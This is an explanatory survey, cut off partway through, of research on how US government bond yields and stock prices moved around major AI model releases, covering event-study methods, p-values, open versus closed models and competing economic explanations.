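An event study measures how much news surprised investors, not what they believe. Suppose investors in one market are sure that AGI will transform the economy by 2030, and investors in another are sure that it never will. If a lab releases a model that is exactly as good as both groups expected, prices don't move and an event study finds no effect in either market, even though long-term interest rates may be many percentage points higher in the first.

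A price can also move in the opposite direction from what investors' beliefs would suggest. If investors thought there was a 40% chance of an AI boom and a disappointing release lowered it to 35%, yields would fall. Someone who saw only the fall might conclude that investors didn't believe in the boom, even though they still thought it was quite likely. Halperin told Roytburg that the fall in long-term yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around releases suggests that the market "has been disappointed", meaning that the models fell short of investors' expectations.

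Averaging price changes over many releases can hide their effect. If investors forecast without bias, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out in the long run, so the average could be close to zero even if every release moved prices a great deal. Researchers therefore need to separate the releases that were better than expected from those that were worse, using a measure other than the prices themselves. Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, counting a release as good news if the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved earlier around the release date. But Metaculus forecasters may not share bond investors' expectations, and a release could change the outlook for growth without bringing AGI, under one particular definition, any closer.

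## What did bond yields do around AI model releases?

Long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points on average around major releases of closed-weight AI models (models whose developers keep the parameters secret) between late 2022 and 2025. Yields may have risen by a similar amount around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The releases may not have caused either change.

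A fall of 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points, is large for this market. It would raise the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%. The fall is also surprising, because Chow and colleagues' theory implies that yields should rise when investors expect AI to speed up growth.

### The 2025 study

Andrews and Farboodi first circulated their results in July 2025 in a draft, *Pricing Transformative AI*, in which yields on many bonds fell by an average of nearly 12 basis points. By September they had switched to medians so that one dramatic event could not drive the result, such as the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1 on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

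The September version covers 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI or the Chinese lab DeepSeek released models. Andrews and Farboodi compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after. The median fall was more than ten basis points for most bonds. Yields barely moved until about five days before a release, then fell until at least the release day and stayed lower for the next three weeks.

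They compared this drop with the changes around 5,000 sets of placebo dates. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme if releases had no effect, and a result is usually considered significant if it is below 0.05. The change was significant for 30-year government bonds (p = 0.038), but not for ten-year bonds (p = 0.150) or one-year bonds (p = 0.231).

Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether yields moved by unusually large amounts in either direction, and found no evidence that they did. Over the same window, the p-value for the size of the change was above 0.5 for every bond.

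To see the difference between the two tests, suppose yields typically move 20 basis points up or down over six weeks. If AI releases brought investors important news, some of it good and some bad, yields might move 30 points up around some releases and 30 points down around others. The test of size would detect this, but the test of direction might not, because the rises and falls would cancel out. Andrews and Farboodi expected a pattern like that and found the reverse. The changes were of ordinary size, but more of them than usual were falls. Andrews told MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he found the fall "very, very surprising". (The article mistakenly describes bond prices as falling too.)

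Bond yields did not move unusually enough during the release periods to distinguish them from other periods, so the evidence depends entirely on a tendency across 15 events. Unrelated economic news could produce the same tendency if it pushed yields down in a few of those periods.

The consistent falls are also odd because investors who forecast without bias would not keep making the same mistake. Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that the 2025 estimates imply releases in 2023 and 2024 together left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when the average yield was only about 4.25%.

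### Thirty releases

In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a version with twice as many release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They included only releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the labs whose models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two AI answers. This excluded DeepSeek. They also added a longer window, from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after.

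More than half of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many windows overlap. February 26, 2025, for example, came two trading days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one day before GPT-4.5. Andrews and Farboodi treat the change in yields on such a day as the sum of a "two days after" effect, a "one day before" effect, similar effects from any other release nearby, and unrelated news. Their regression is

Δy(t) = Σ_τ Σ_j α(j) × 1{t = τ + j} + ε(t)

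Here Δy(t) is the change in a bond's yield on day t, and τ stands for each release date in turn. The term 1{t = τ + j} equals one if day t is j trading days after release τ (before it if j is negative), and zero otherwise. The regression finds the effects α(j) that best fit all the days together, and ε(t) is the part of Δy(t) these effects don't account for. Adding up α(j) from j = −15 to j = 15 gives the total change over the shorter window.

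The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighbouring releases add up. If GPT-5 mattered more to investors than Grok 4.1, the regression can attribute some of GPT-5's effect to the wrong day. Andrews and Farboodi consider the method imperfect but better than ignoring the overlap.

### Random dates and shifted yields

Andrews and Farboodi used both of their placebo methods to judge whether the falls could be due to chance. In the permutation test, they ran the regression on 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random within each calendar year. If 2% of the random sets produce a lower total than the real dates, the p-value is about 0.04, because the test doubles that share to allow for unusual rises as well as falls.

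This test assumes that labs release models at random times within a year, but releases may cluster because a lab might rush out a model after a rival's launch.

The time-shift test accounts for clusters of releases because it shifts the release dates relative to the yields, by up to 199 trading days, while keeping the gaps between releases the same. If the real alignment gives a lower total than nearly all the shifted ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last event, so Andrews and Farboodi left out the eight release dates after July 7, 2025. Leaving them out makes a real effect harder to detect.

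They also accounted for testing many bonds at once. They recorded the most extreme result for any bond in each random or shifted sample, then compared the most extreme result in the real data with these. This gave one corrected p-value for each test and window.

### Good news and bad news

Andrews and Farboodi classified each release as good or bad news by how the median Metaculus forecast for the date of the first general AI system changed from 15 trading days before the release to 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

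The table gives the corrected p-values.

| Releases | Permutation, 15-day window | Permutation, 30-day window | Time-shift, 15-day window | Time-shift, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the AGI date nearer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed it back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all the releases together, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05. Neither test gives a significant result for the 30-day window, which Andrews and Farboodi say they prefer. They suggest focusing on the shorter window if most of the reaction comes in the 15 days before a release. This is sensible, but they learned the timing of the reaction from the same yields they were testing. They also combine the two windows by doubling the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 under permutation and 0.160 under time-shift.

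The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that brought the AGI date nearer. The same rule gives 0.014 and 0.060.

Yields fell around the 17 "good" releases but did not rise around the 13 "bad" ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good releases and 0.5 points around the bad ones. If investors care about more than one date, the bad releases may have been mildly good news to them. This evidence comes almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, though, because by autumn 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95% and had little room to rise.

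The choice of Metaculus question may also matter. In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi found that forecast dates for "weakly general" AI, an easier target, moved earlier around releases. Forecast dates for the harder target, which they later used to sort the releases, showed no clear shift. Sorting by the easier question might have put some releases in the other group.

Finding a significant effect in one group but not the other also doesn't prove that the groups differ. The second group is smaller, so noise could be hiding a similar effect. Andrews and Farboodi address this with a rank correlation. They rank the 30 releases by how far the AGI forecast moved and again by how far yields moved, then compare the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

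In the 15-day window, yields tended to fall more when a release brought the AGI date further forward. The correlation was 0.59 for 20-year government bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. The corrected p-value was 0.003, the lowest in the study. In the 30-day window, the correlations dropped to 0.17 and 0.22, and the p-value was 0.441.

The figure of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence, because this test doesn't account for overlapping windows. OpenAI, xAI and Google released models on November 12, 17 and 18, 2025. The three windows cover nearly the same days, so their changes in yields and forecasts are bound to be similar, but the test counts them as three separate observations.

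### Checks on the result

Yields still fell around the good-news releases when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates. The drop remained at least marginally significant over parts of the window when they left out any single date, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made it insignificant.

They also controlled for surprises in economic data, expected stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news, using each day's figures and those of the previous 15 trading days. The falls in longer-term bond yields remained significant, both with these controls and when the random dates were drawn only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, technology conferences or government bond auctions. The falls are therefore unlikely to be due to labs happening to release models near one of these events.

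Yields fell around good-news releases in each of the three periods studied, 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, though each estimate was imprecise. The 2025 result matters most because seven of that year's releases came after Andrews and Farboodi had reported falling yields. The pattern could have reversed in the new data, but it did not. Results for bad-news releases varied much more between periods.

Other market evidence is mixed. Yields on the bonds of financially sound companies fell much as government yields did, but trading volume in government bonds did not change noticeably. Ordinary government bonds also gained value relative to inflation-protected ones (TIPS) with the same payment date, at least for bonds with nine or more years left. A change in the perceived chance of extinction or unlimited plenty would have affected both kinds of bond equally, so it can't be the whole explanation.

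### Open-weight models

The four labs in the 2026 study keep their best models closed. In a study published in January 2026, Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, examined whether yields behaved differently around open-weight releases. He looked at 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open models came mainly from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral, with a few from Google and OpenAI.

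Björkegren found that the median yield on long-term government bonds fell by roughly ten basis points around closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi had reported, but rose by roughly ten around open releases. When he combined the two groups, the change was close to zero.

His regression, which adjusts for overlapping windows and the general trend in yields, gives somewhat larger figures. The table lists the estimated changes, in basis points, by the 15th trading day after a release.

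| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5-year | −19.8 | +11.6 | 31.4 |
| 10-year | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30-year | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

The strongest evidence is for the difference between open and closed releases, which has a p-value below 0.01 for every bond in the table except the one-year bond. The rise around open releases is less certain, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.13 for the three longer bonds, and it was not statistically distinguishable from zero in some of Björkegren's other tests. His main margins of error are also slightly too narrow. When he checked them against random dates, his 95% ranges contained the correct value only 91% to 92% of the time. However, a permutation test gave similar results.

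Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many are Chinese. Björkegren therefore divided the releases by Arena score and by how far they were behind the best model at the time, and divided the open releases by whether a Chinese lab had made them. None of these characteristics consistently explained the changes in yields.

If he is right, the rises around open releases offset most of the falls, so the total is no longer implausible. But the result also makes it harder to believe that yields were responding to AI progress itself, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both. The difference might arise because investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or open and closed releases might have coincided with different economic news.

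### Why the two studies disagree about forecasts

Björkegren also split the releases he studied by the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved, and found no meaningful difference in yields. Andrews and Farboodi used the same Metaculus question but found that yields fell mainly around good news.

The mix of open and closed models could explain much of the disagreement. If good news about closed models lowers yields and good news about open models raises them, combining the two hides both effects. Björkegren looked at the groups separately and found hints of this. Yields fell more around closed-model releases that brought the AGI date nearer, as in Andrews and Farboodi's study, and rose very slightly more when the news about open models was good. He describes these estimates as extremely imprecise, so they are compatible with Andrews and Farboodi's result but add little support to it.

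When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 open releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their original 30, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less significant. This is consistent with Björkegren's findings, because only a third of the models in the larger sample were open, compared with about half in his. If each closed release lowered the 30-year yield by 17.6 basis points and each open one raised it by 12.8, the yield would fall by an average of about eight basis points in Andrews and Farboodi's larger sample, but by less than three in Björkegren's.

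The studies also date some releases differently. The 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study puts Grok 1.5 in May 2024, OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 (when a preview came out) and Gemini 2.0 in January 2025. Björkegren puts Grok 1.5 in March 2024 and the other two in December 2024, as Andrews and Farboodi did in 2025. These gaps are longer than the 15-day window, so for these three models the studies measured yields and forecasts over entirely different days. Björkegren's sample also ends in August 2025, before the last five release dates in Andrews and Farboodi's.

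The two studies also ran different tests. Björkegren tested whether the good-news and bad-news groups differed from each other, using 30-year bonds. Andrews and Farboodi compared each group with random dates, using many bonds. A difference between the two groups is harder to detect with so few releases, so Björkegren's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. However, Andrews and Farboodi have not established that the groups differ either.

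### How strong is the evidence?

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) also found that the ten-year yield fell around the original 2023–24 releases, by an average of 6.6 basis points over three days and 9.0 over fifteen. If most of the fall happened within three days, unrelated news is a less likely cause.

Christensen and Rudebusch found a much smaller change. They used bond prices to make daily estimates of the natural real interest rate, which is the short-term rate, after inflation, that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Over three-day windows around 26 releases up to September 2025, their four estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about one basis point per release. The natural rate should change less than ten-year yields because it excludes expected inflation and the extra return investors want for holding long-term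 bonds. Since the estimates fell around AI releases, the releases do not explain why the estimates had risen by about a percentage point since 2020 and 2021.

These studies all found that yields fell, but they are not independent replications because they use nearly the same releases and the same bond market. Any coincidence that distorted one result would probably distort the others.

The p-values also don't account for the choices researchers made during the analysis. Between 2025 and 2026, Andrews and Farboodi changed the list of labs, the dates of some releases, the way they averaged the changes in yields and the Metaculus question they used. They had good reasons for several of these changes, and they still found a fall in yields after making all of them. But different reasonable choices might have produced a less striking result, as they did when Björkegren included open models.

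Long-term yields were probably lower after closed releases than chance would explain. It is less certain that the releases caused this. The link with AGI forecasts is the least certain part of the finding, because it depends on one forecasting question and the rank correlation largely disappears in the longer window.

New releases would provide a better test than more analysis of old ones. None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, includes a model released in 2026. Researchers could choose the labs, dates and windows in advance, then test the predictions that yields fall around closed releases and rise around open ones. There will not be enough data to run Andrews and Farboodi's time-shift test on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, until about the middle of 2027.

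## Why would good news about AI lower bond yields?

Bond yields fell around releases of closed-weight models, most clearly when forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier. Under the simplest theory, good news about AI should raise yields, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Economists have proposed several explanations for the falls, but none fits all the evidence, and the falls may be a coincidence.

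### Were investors disappointed?

The simple theory can explain a fall in yields if investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extinction and unlimited plenty had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi estimated how much these beliefs would have had to change. They used forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for lending in some future period. For example, if a ten-year bond yields 2% and a 20-year bond yields 3%, the longer bond implies a rate of about 4% a year in the second decade. They chose real forward rates starting ten years ahead, which leaves time for AI to affect growth.

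Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, because people save more as a precaution. But the effect should be larger at longer horizons, since errors in expected growth compound. If growth is one percentage point a year higher than expected, incomes are about 1% higher than expected after one year and about 22% higher after 20. Rates actually fell by nearly the same amount at every horizon, so this kind of uncertainty probably explains little of the fall.

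Forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. If the whole fall happened because investors thought extinction or plenty had become less likely, they must have cut their estimate of that chance by 0.098 percentage points a year. If it happened only because they expected slower growth, they must have cut their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, assuming a risk aversion (γ in the interest-rate equation) of 2, which means each point of growth adds two points to the rate.

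Over 30 releases, the yearly probability would have fallen by a total of 2.93 percentage points, or expected annual spending growth by 1.47 points. Both are hard to believe. If people had expected their spending to grow by 2% a year, they would have given up most of that expectation. The probability can't go below zero, so investors would have had to start at 2.93% a year or more, which adds up to at least a 59% chance over 30 years. That belief alone would add nearly three points to long-term real rates, but the 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%.

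Björkegren points out that news between releases may also have changed investors' beliefs. If that news made investors more optimistic again, the totals would be less of a problem. But then releases would have to disappoint investors repeatedly while other AI news kept pleasing them.

The timing of the falls also counts against disappointment as the explanation. Disappointed investors should have pushed yields down most around releases that made AGI look further away, but yields fell most around releases that made it look closer. Bond traders may have expected more than the forecasters on Metaculus did, but it would still be strange for the models that most impressed the forecasters to disappoint the traders most.

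### People who expect to lose out

The simple theory treats the economy as one saver, but AI could make some people poorer while average income rises. Suppose an economy consists of a shareholder and a worker who keeps her savings in government bonds, and each spends $50,000 a year. After a new AI model comes out, both expect that the shareholder will eventually spend $80,000 a year and the worker $45,000. Total spending would rise by 25%, but with γ at 2, an extra future dollar would be worth about 23% more to the worker than before. She therefore buys more bonds and accepts a lower yield.

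People who expect AI to make them rich would rather borrow than save, and if they could borrow freely, they would push interest rates back up. The explanation therefore requires what economists call incomplete markets, in which these people can't borrow without limit and workers can't buy insurance against losing their jobs to AI.

Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which the gains from AI are shared unequally and the safe interest rate falls close to zero while growth soars. According to the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%, but the effect on bond yields is "muted" at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. The model therefore matches the direction of the yield changes but probably not their size, because 30 falls of about a tenth of a percentage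 point would add up to a large effect.

The result also depends on who gains from AI and how. In Maresca's 2025 model, households compete for wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise instead of falling. Rates settle at about 35% once AI has raised growth to 30%.

Workers may save more simply because they think they might lose their jobs. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investment company PIMCO, suggests this as a reason for falling yields around AI releases. Donaldson, Kim and Mehra describe a similar effect without AI in *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline in the Real Interest Rate*. In their model, less stable wages make workers want more safe assets, and greater inequality makes shareholders want more of them too. Andrews and Farboodi's finding about uncertainty doesn't rule this out, because it concerns growth in the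 whole economy rather than risks to individuals.

A small risk of a large loss could have a big effect on yields. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) uses the fear of losing out to AI to explain high prices for AI shares. (AI agents wrote the paper, apart from its preface.) Andrews and Farboodi note that the same fear might raise bond prices too. A bond is especially valuable to its owner if her income collapses. With γ at 2, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to her if her spending halved. A rise of only 0.03 percentage points in the yearly chance of such a loss would lower yields by about 0.1 percentage points. That is a much smaller change in probability than the simple theory needs, and faster AI progress could plausibly cause it.

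### Rich savers

Yields could also fall without anyone expecting to be worse off. Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, so if AI makes them richer, total saving should rise and interest rates should fall.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which workers spend all their wages. The owners of capital save because they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. In the long run, the real interest rate is

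r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is the owners' impatience, W is their wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth itself. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. Doubling the owners' wealth lowers it to about 1.3%. AI makes them wealthier because data centres do work that people used to do, and the income from that work goes to whoever owns the data centres. Wages eventually rise as well, although workers get a smaller share of total income.

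In the January 2026 version of Caballero's paper, the required return on capital falls gradually during an AI boom. In the July revision, the interest rate rises during the boom because investment takes so much money, and it is lower only after companies have built enough AI capital. If investors lose their optimism too early, the economy returns to its starting point without reaching the lower rate. Caballero says the fall in long-term yields around model releases is consistent with the lower rate at the end of a successful boom.

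Andrews and Farboodi found that, around the good-news releases, inflation-protected yields fell most on the shortest bonds they studied. This is evidence against the idea that bond investors expected the July version to come true, because that expectation should raise short-term real rates and lower rates for the distant future.

The model is also hard to test against the size of changes in yields, because it doesn't show how far one release should move them. Its interest rate is the return on owning capital, with no separate market for government bonds, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

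### A safer US government

Kung, Lustig and Paron propose that faster growth makes US government debt safer. When incomes rise, tax revenue rises slightly faster, because people move into higher tax brackets. But much government spending doesn't rise automatically with productivity. The cost of Medicare, for instance, depends heavily on how many people turn 65.

They use estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for Congress. If productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security. Faster growth would have roughly the opposite effect.

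To value this, they treat the debt as a claim on future primary surpluses, which are taxes minus all spending except interest:

| Present value, in trillions of dollars | Current forecast | With 0.1 points more growth |
|---|---|---|
| Surpluses in the next 30 years | −12.5 | −11.2 |
| Surpluses after that | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Government debt | 32.1 | 33.4 |

The debt's value rises by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. It would rise by $2.5 trillion if interest rates stayed the same, but Kung and colleagues assume that real rates rise with growth. They chose the value of the later surpluses to match the current market price of the debt, so they are assuming that the government will somehow repair its finances after 2055.

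The effect on yields is less clear. In their April 2026 post, Kung and colleagues put the fall at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. The lower figure is about right for a 4% price rise if the average bond has roughly six years to run. At that figure, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only 0.013 points per release to produce the average fall of nine basis points that Kung and colleagues measured around 17 releases. The total for all 17 would be about 0.2 points, which is plausible.

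But bond traders seem to react much less to the government's finances than this calculation assumes. *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (Gomez Cram, Kung and Lustig, 2025) measured how yields moved when the CBO published the cost of proposed laws. Its estimates imply that a lasting deficit increase of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 6.75 basis points. At that rate, 17 falls of nine basis points each would require a lasting deficit cut of about 23% of GDP.

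No plausible AI boom would cut the deficit by that much. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut it by about 5% of GDP by 2036. Side effects of AI, such as longer lives, could undo more than half of that reduction. Congress could also spend the gains. Kung and colleagues acknowledge that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

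Another test uses credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower failing to pay. If AI news made investors less worried about a US default, this insurance should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance on US government debt, although five-year yields fell. Some changes around good-news releases were significant, but only early in the window.

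This is weaker evidence against Kung and colleagues than it first appears, because they don't attribute any of the fall in yields to a lower risk of default. They divide the 101 basis points into three parts:

- 39 from lower expected inflation
- 44 from a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds
- 17 from a higher convenience yield, the return investors give up because government bonds are safe and easy to sell.

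A government with too much debt can let inflation reduce its real value without missing a payment, and default insurance wouldn't pay out.

The inflation data are a better test of Andrews and Farboodi's account. If good AI news improved the government's finances, expected inflation should have fallen most clearly around good-news releases. They measured expected inflation by the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected bond yields. That gap shrank at every maturity around bad-news releases, but only for longer bonds around good-news releases, where the change was marginally significant only for the longest bonds.

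Corporate bonds don't support the explanation either. The gap between corporate and government bond yields widened around bad-news releases, but it should have widened around good-news ones if government debt had become safer relative to company debt. Andrews and Farboodi treat this result cautiously because AI news also changes the risk of lending to companies that are betting heavily on AI.

### Coincidence and company borrowing

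With so few releases, the result could well be a coincidence. Three of the six release dates in 2023 fell between November 3 and December 6, so other news that lowered yields in those weeks could affect the result three times.

Company borrowing should have pushed yields up. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that government yields were higher than at the start of the year, partly because companies had issued so many bonds to pay for AI. One investor put their capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year. If an impressive model encourages companies to borrow more, whatever lowered yields around the releases must have outweighed the effect of that borrowing.

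Good news could also, in principle, lower interest rates by reducing borrowing, because a firm that expects much better technology next year may put off buying equipment now. But that is hard to reconcile with how fast technology companies have been building data centres.

### Good news, bad news and open models

If good news about AI lowers yields because workers are worried, rich people save more or government debt becomes safer, then bad news should raise yields. Yields did not rise around the bad-news releases, but Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were mildly good news by other measures. If so, any of the three explanations could still be right, and the lack of a rise doesn't help to choose between them.

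The rise in yields around open-weight releases, if it is real, is more useful evidence. Anyone can run an open model, whereas a closed one mainly enriches its owner. Björkegren cites research showing that open models can cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. Open models may therefore spread the gains from AI among more people. If these people expect to be richer, they have less reason to save, and yields should rise. Björkegren also suggests that open models let more kinds of company invest in AI, which would increase the demand for borrowing.

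Explanations based on who owns the gains therefore fit the reversal fairly well. Those based on fear of unemployment don't, because an open model can replace a worker as easily as a closed one can.

The reversal also counts against the idea that AI makes government debt safer. Growth should bring in tax revenue whether the models behind it are open or closed. Open models might produce less taxable profit, but that would explain a smaller fall in yields rather than a rise. Björkegren also found that the dollar weakened around closed releases and strengthened around open ones, whereas better US government finances would normally increase demand for dollars.

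Some people think open models are more dangerous because users can remove their safeguards. If investors agreed, a higher perceived risk of extinction could explain why yields rose around open releases, but not why they fell around closed ones.

Unequal ownership of AI's gains fits the direction of these changes better than the other economic explanations do, but nobody has shown that it could make them this large. The reversal could be a coincidence only if open and closed models happened to come out in periods when the bond market was behaving differently.

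### What evidence would help?

The explanations make different predictions about what should follow good news about AI:

| Explanation | Investors' forecasts of growth | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | Fall | Investors say the model was worse than they expected |
| People who expect to lose out | Rise | Workers in jobs that AI can do buy more bonds |
| Rich savers | Rise | Owners of AI companies save more; short-term real rates rise and distant ones fall |
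| Safer government debt | Rise | Yields fall most in countries with large debts |
| Coincidence | No consistent change | Yields stop falling around new releases |

Researchers could collect much of this evidence by asking the same bond investors, shortly before and after each major release, how much growth they expect over the next ten years and how they expect their own incomes to change. If yields fell while growth forecasts rose, disappointment would be an unlikely cause. If the investors who bought bonds also expected their own incomes to fall, that would support Maresca's explanation over Caballero's.

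Comparing yields across countries would help test the government-debt explanation. Faster growth should help a heavily indebted government more than one with little debt, so the indebted government's yields should fall further. If both governments' yields fell equally, a change in global saving would be a more likely cause than an improvement in government finances.

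## What did share prices do around AI model releases?

The US stock market as a whole did not move detectably around major AI model releases between 2022 and 2025, but some companies' shares rose relative to others. In the two weeks after ChatGPT came out, shares of companies whose employees did the kind of work it could speed up gained about 5% relative to shares of companies whose employees mostly did not. A study of 29 later releases used a different measure of companies' exposure to AI and found a smaller and less certain gap.

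### The S&P 500 and Nvidia

Andrews and Farboodi applied the method from their bond study to the S&P 500 and to Nvidia, whose chips several of the main labs use. The method covers the 30 trading days before and after each release. Both the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly stayed close to their averages for placebo dates, around good-news and bad-news releases alike. The few significant differences came early in the window, well before the release.

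The comparison with placebo dates is very important for Nvidia because its share price rose more than tenfold between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2025. Its gain over an ordinary stretch of 60 trading days was roughly 20%, so a 20% rise around model releases would be about the same as the rise around random dates.

The test could also have missed a fairly large effect. Suppose Nvidia's daily returns have a standard deviation of 3%. Over 60 days that grows to about 23%, and averaging across 17 separate releases reduces it to about 6%, so the test would detect only an average effect larger than about 11%. For the S&P 500, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, the threshold would be nearly 4%. The companies in the index were worth about $50 trillion at the start of 2025, so releases could have added $1.5 trillion to their value without the test detecting it.

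An index can also stay flat while the companies in it move in opposite directions. If a new model helps an insurer cut costs and takes customers from a translation agency, the insurer's share price rises and the agency's falls. Comparing companies' share prices can reveal these opposite moves.

### ChatGPT and office work

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, compared companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could speed up. They measured this in three steps:

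1. They took 19,265 tasks from a US government database that describes 923 occupations, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo score each one. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on ChatGPT, and 0 otherwise.
2. They averaged the scores of the tasks in each occupation.
3. They averaged the occupations in each company, weighted by how many of its employees worked in them. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn and other online profiles and dated from March 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

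For example, if an occupation has 20 tasks, and four score 1 and six score 0.5, its exposure is 7 out of 20, or 35%. A company with half its staff in that occupation and half in one with 5% exposure would have an exposure of 20%.

About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5. White-collar occupations had an average exposure of 40%, compared with 9% for blue-collar and service occupations. Among the largest companies, IBM, Intuit and S&P Global had some of the highest exposure, and Starbucks, Walmart and UPS had some of the lowest.

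The researchers supplied the definitions of what ChatGPT could do, and a language model only matched task descriptions to them, so the method is less circular than it may sound. The model's scores also agreed well with those of research assistants on a sample of tasks.

Eisfeldt and colleagues divided 2,518 listed companies into five groups by exposure and followed their shares from November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to December 14. After adjusting for overall market movements, the most exposed group earned 0.44 percentage points a day more than the least exposed, or almost 5 percentage points over 11 trading days. This figure measures the gap between the two groups, not how much exposed companies' shares rose or how the market as a whole moved.

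Part of the gap reflects other differences between the companies. Shares in small companies tend to move together, for instance, as do shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets. Researchers often remove such patterns with a five-factor model, which accounts for overall market movements and for each company's size, share price relative to assets, profitability and investment. According to *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, this adjustment reduces the daily gap to 0.35 percentage points, or just under 4% over the whole window.

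Eisfeldt and colleagues found that the gap remained when they compared companies within the same industry, when they left out the technology sector, and when they controlled for signs that a company sold AI products, such as AI terms in its annual report. These checks tested whether the gap arose because the exposed companies were technology firms that would sell AI products.

The gains seem to have come from the prospect of companies needing fewer workers. The effect on share prices was 75% larger for exposure of a job's core tasks, which makes the whole job easier to replace, than for exposure overall. After ChatGPT's release, more exposed occupations had fewer job advertisements and slightly lower relative wages, while analysts raised their profit forecasts for more exposed companies. These findings give some support to one explanation of the fall in bond yields, that investors expect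 company owners to gain from AI at workers' expense.

The main weakness is that the study covers only one release. It compares thousands of companies, but over a single fortnight, and any other news that favoured office-based companies would have produced the same gap. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and US shares jumped. The fortnight ended on the day of the Fed's next rate decision. In the first version of the study, from May 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported that more exposed industries tended to have fewer physical assets and higher valuations, and such companies can be more sensitive to interest rates.

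The five-factor adjustment should remove some of this effect. Characteristics such as size, valuation and physical assets each explain at most about 11% of the difference in exposure between individual companies. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though they could explain part of it.

Investors also seem to have reacted slowly. In the first version, the gap kept widening for several weeks and passed 9% by March 31, 2023. GPT-4 had come out and Silicon Valley Bank had failed by then, so the full 9% should not be attributed to ChatGPT. The later version reports no reversal after the two weeks, which is evidence against the gap being due to a brief burst of enthusiasm.

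### Twenty-nine frontier releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studied many releases instead of one, and based its measure of exposure on how much people use AI. The data cover 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. The researchers estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are probably more technically skilled than most AI users.

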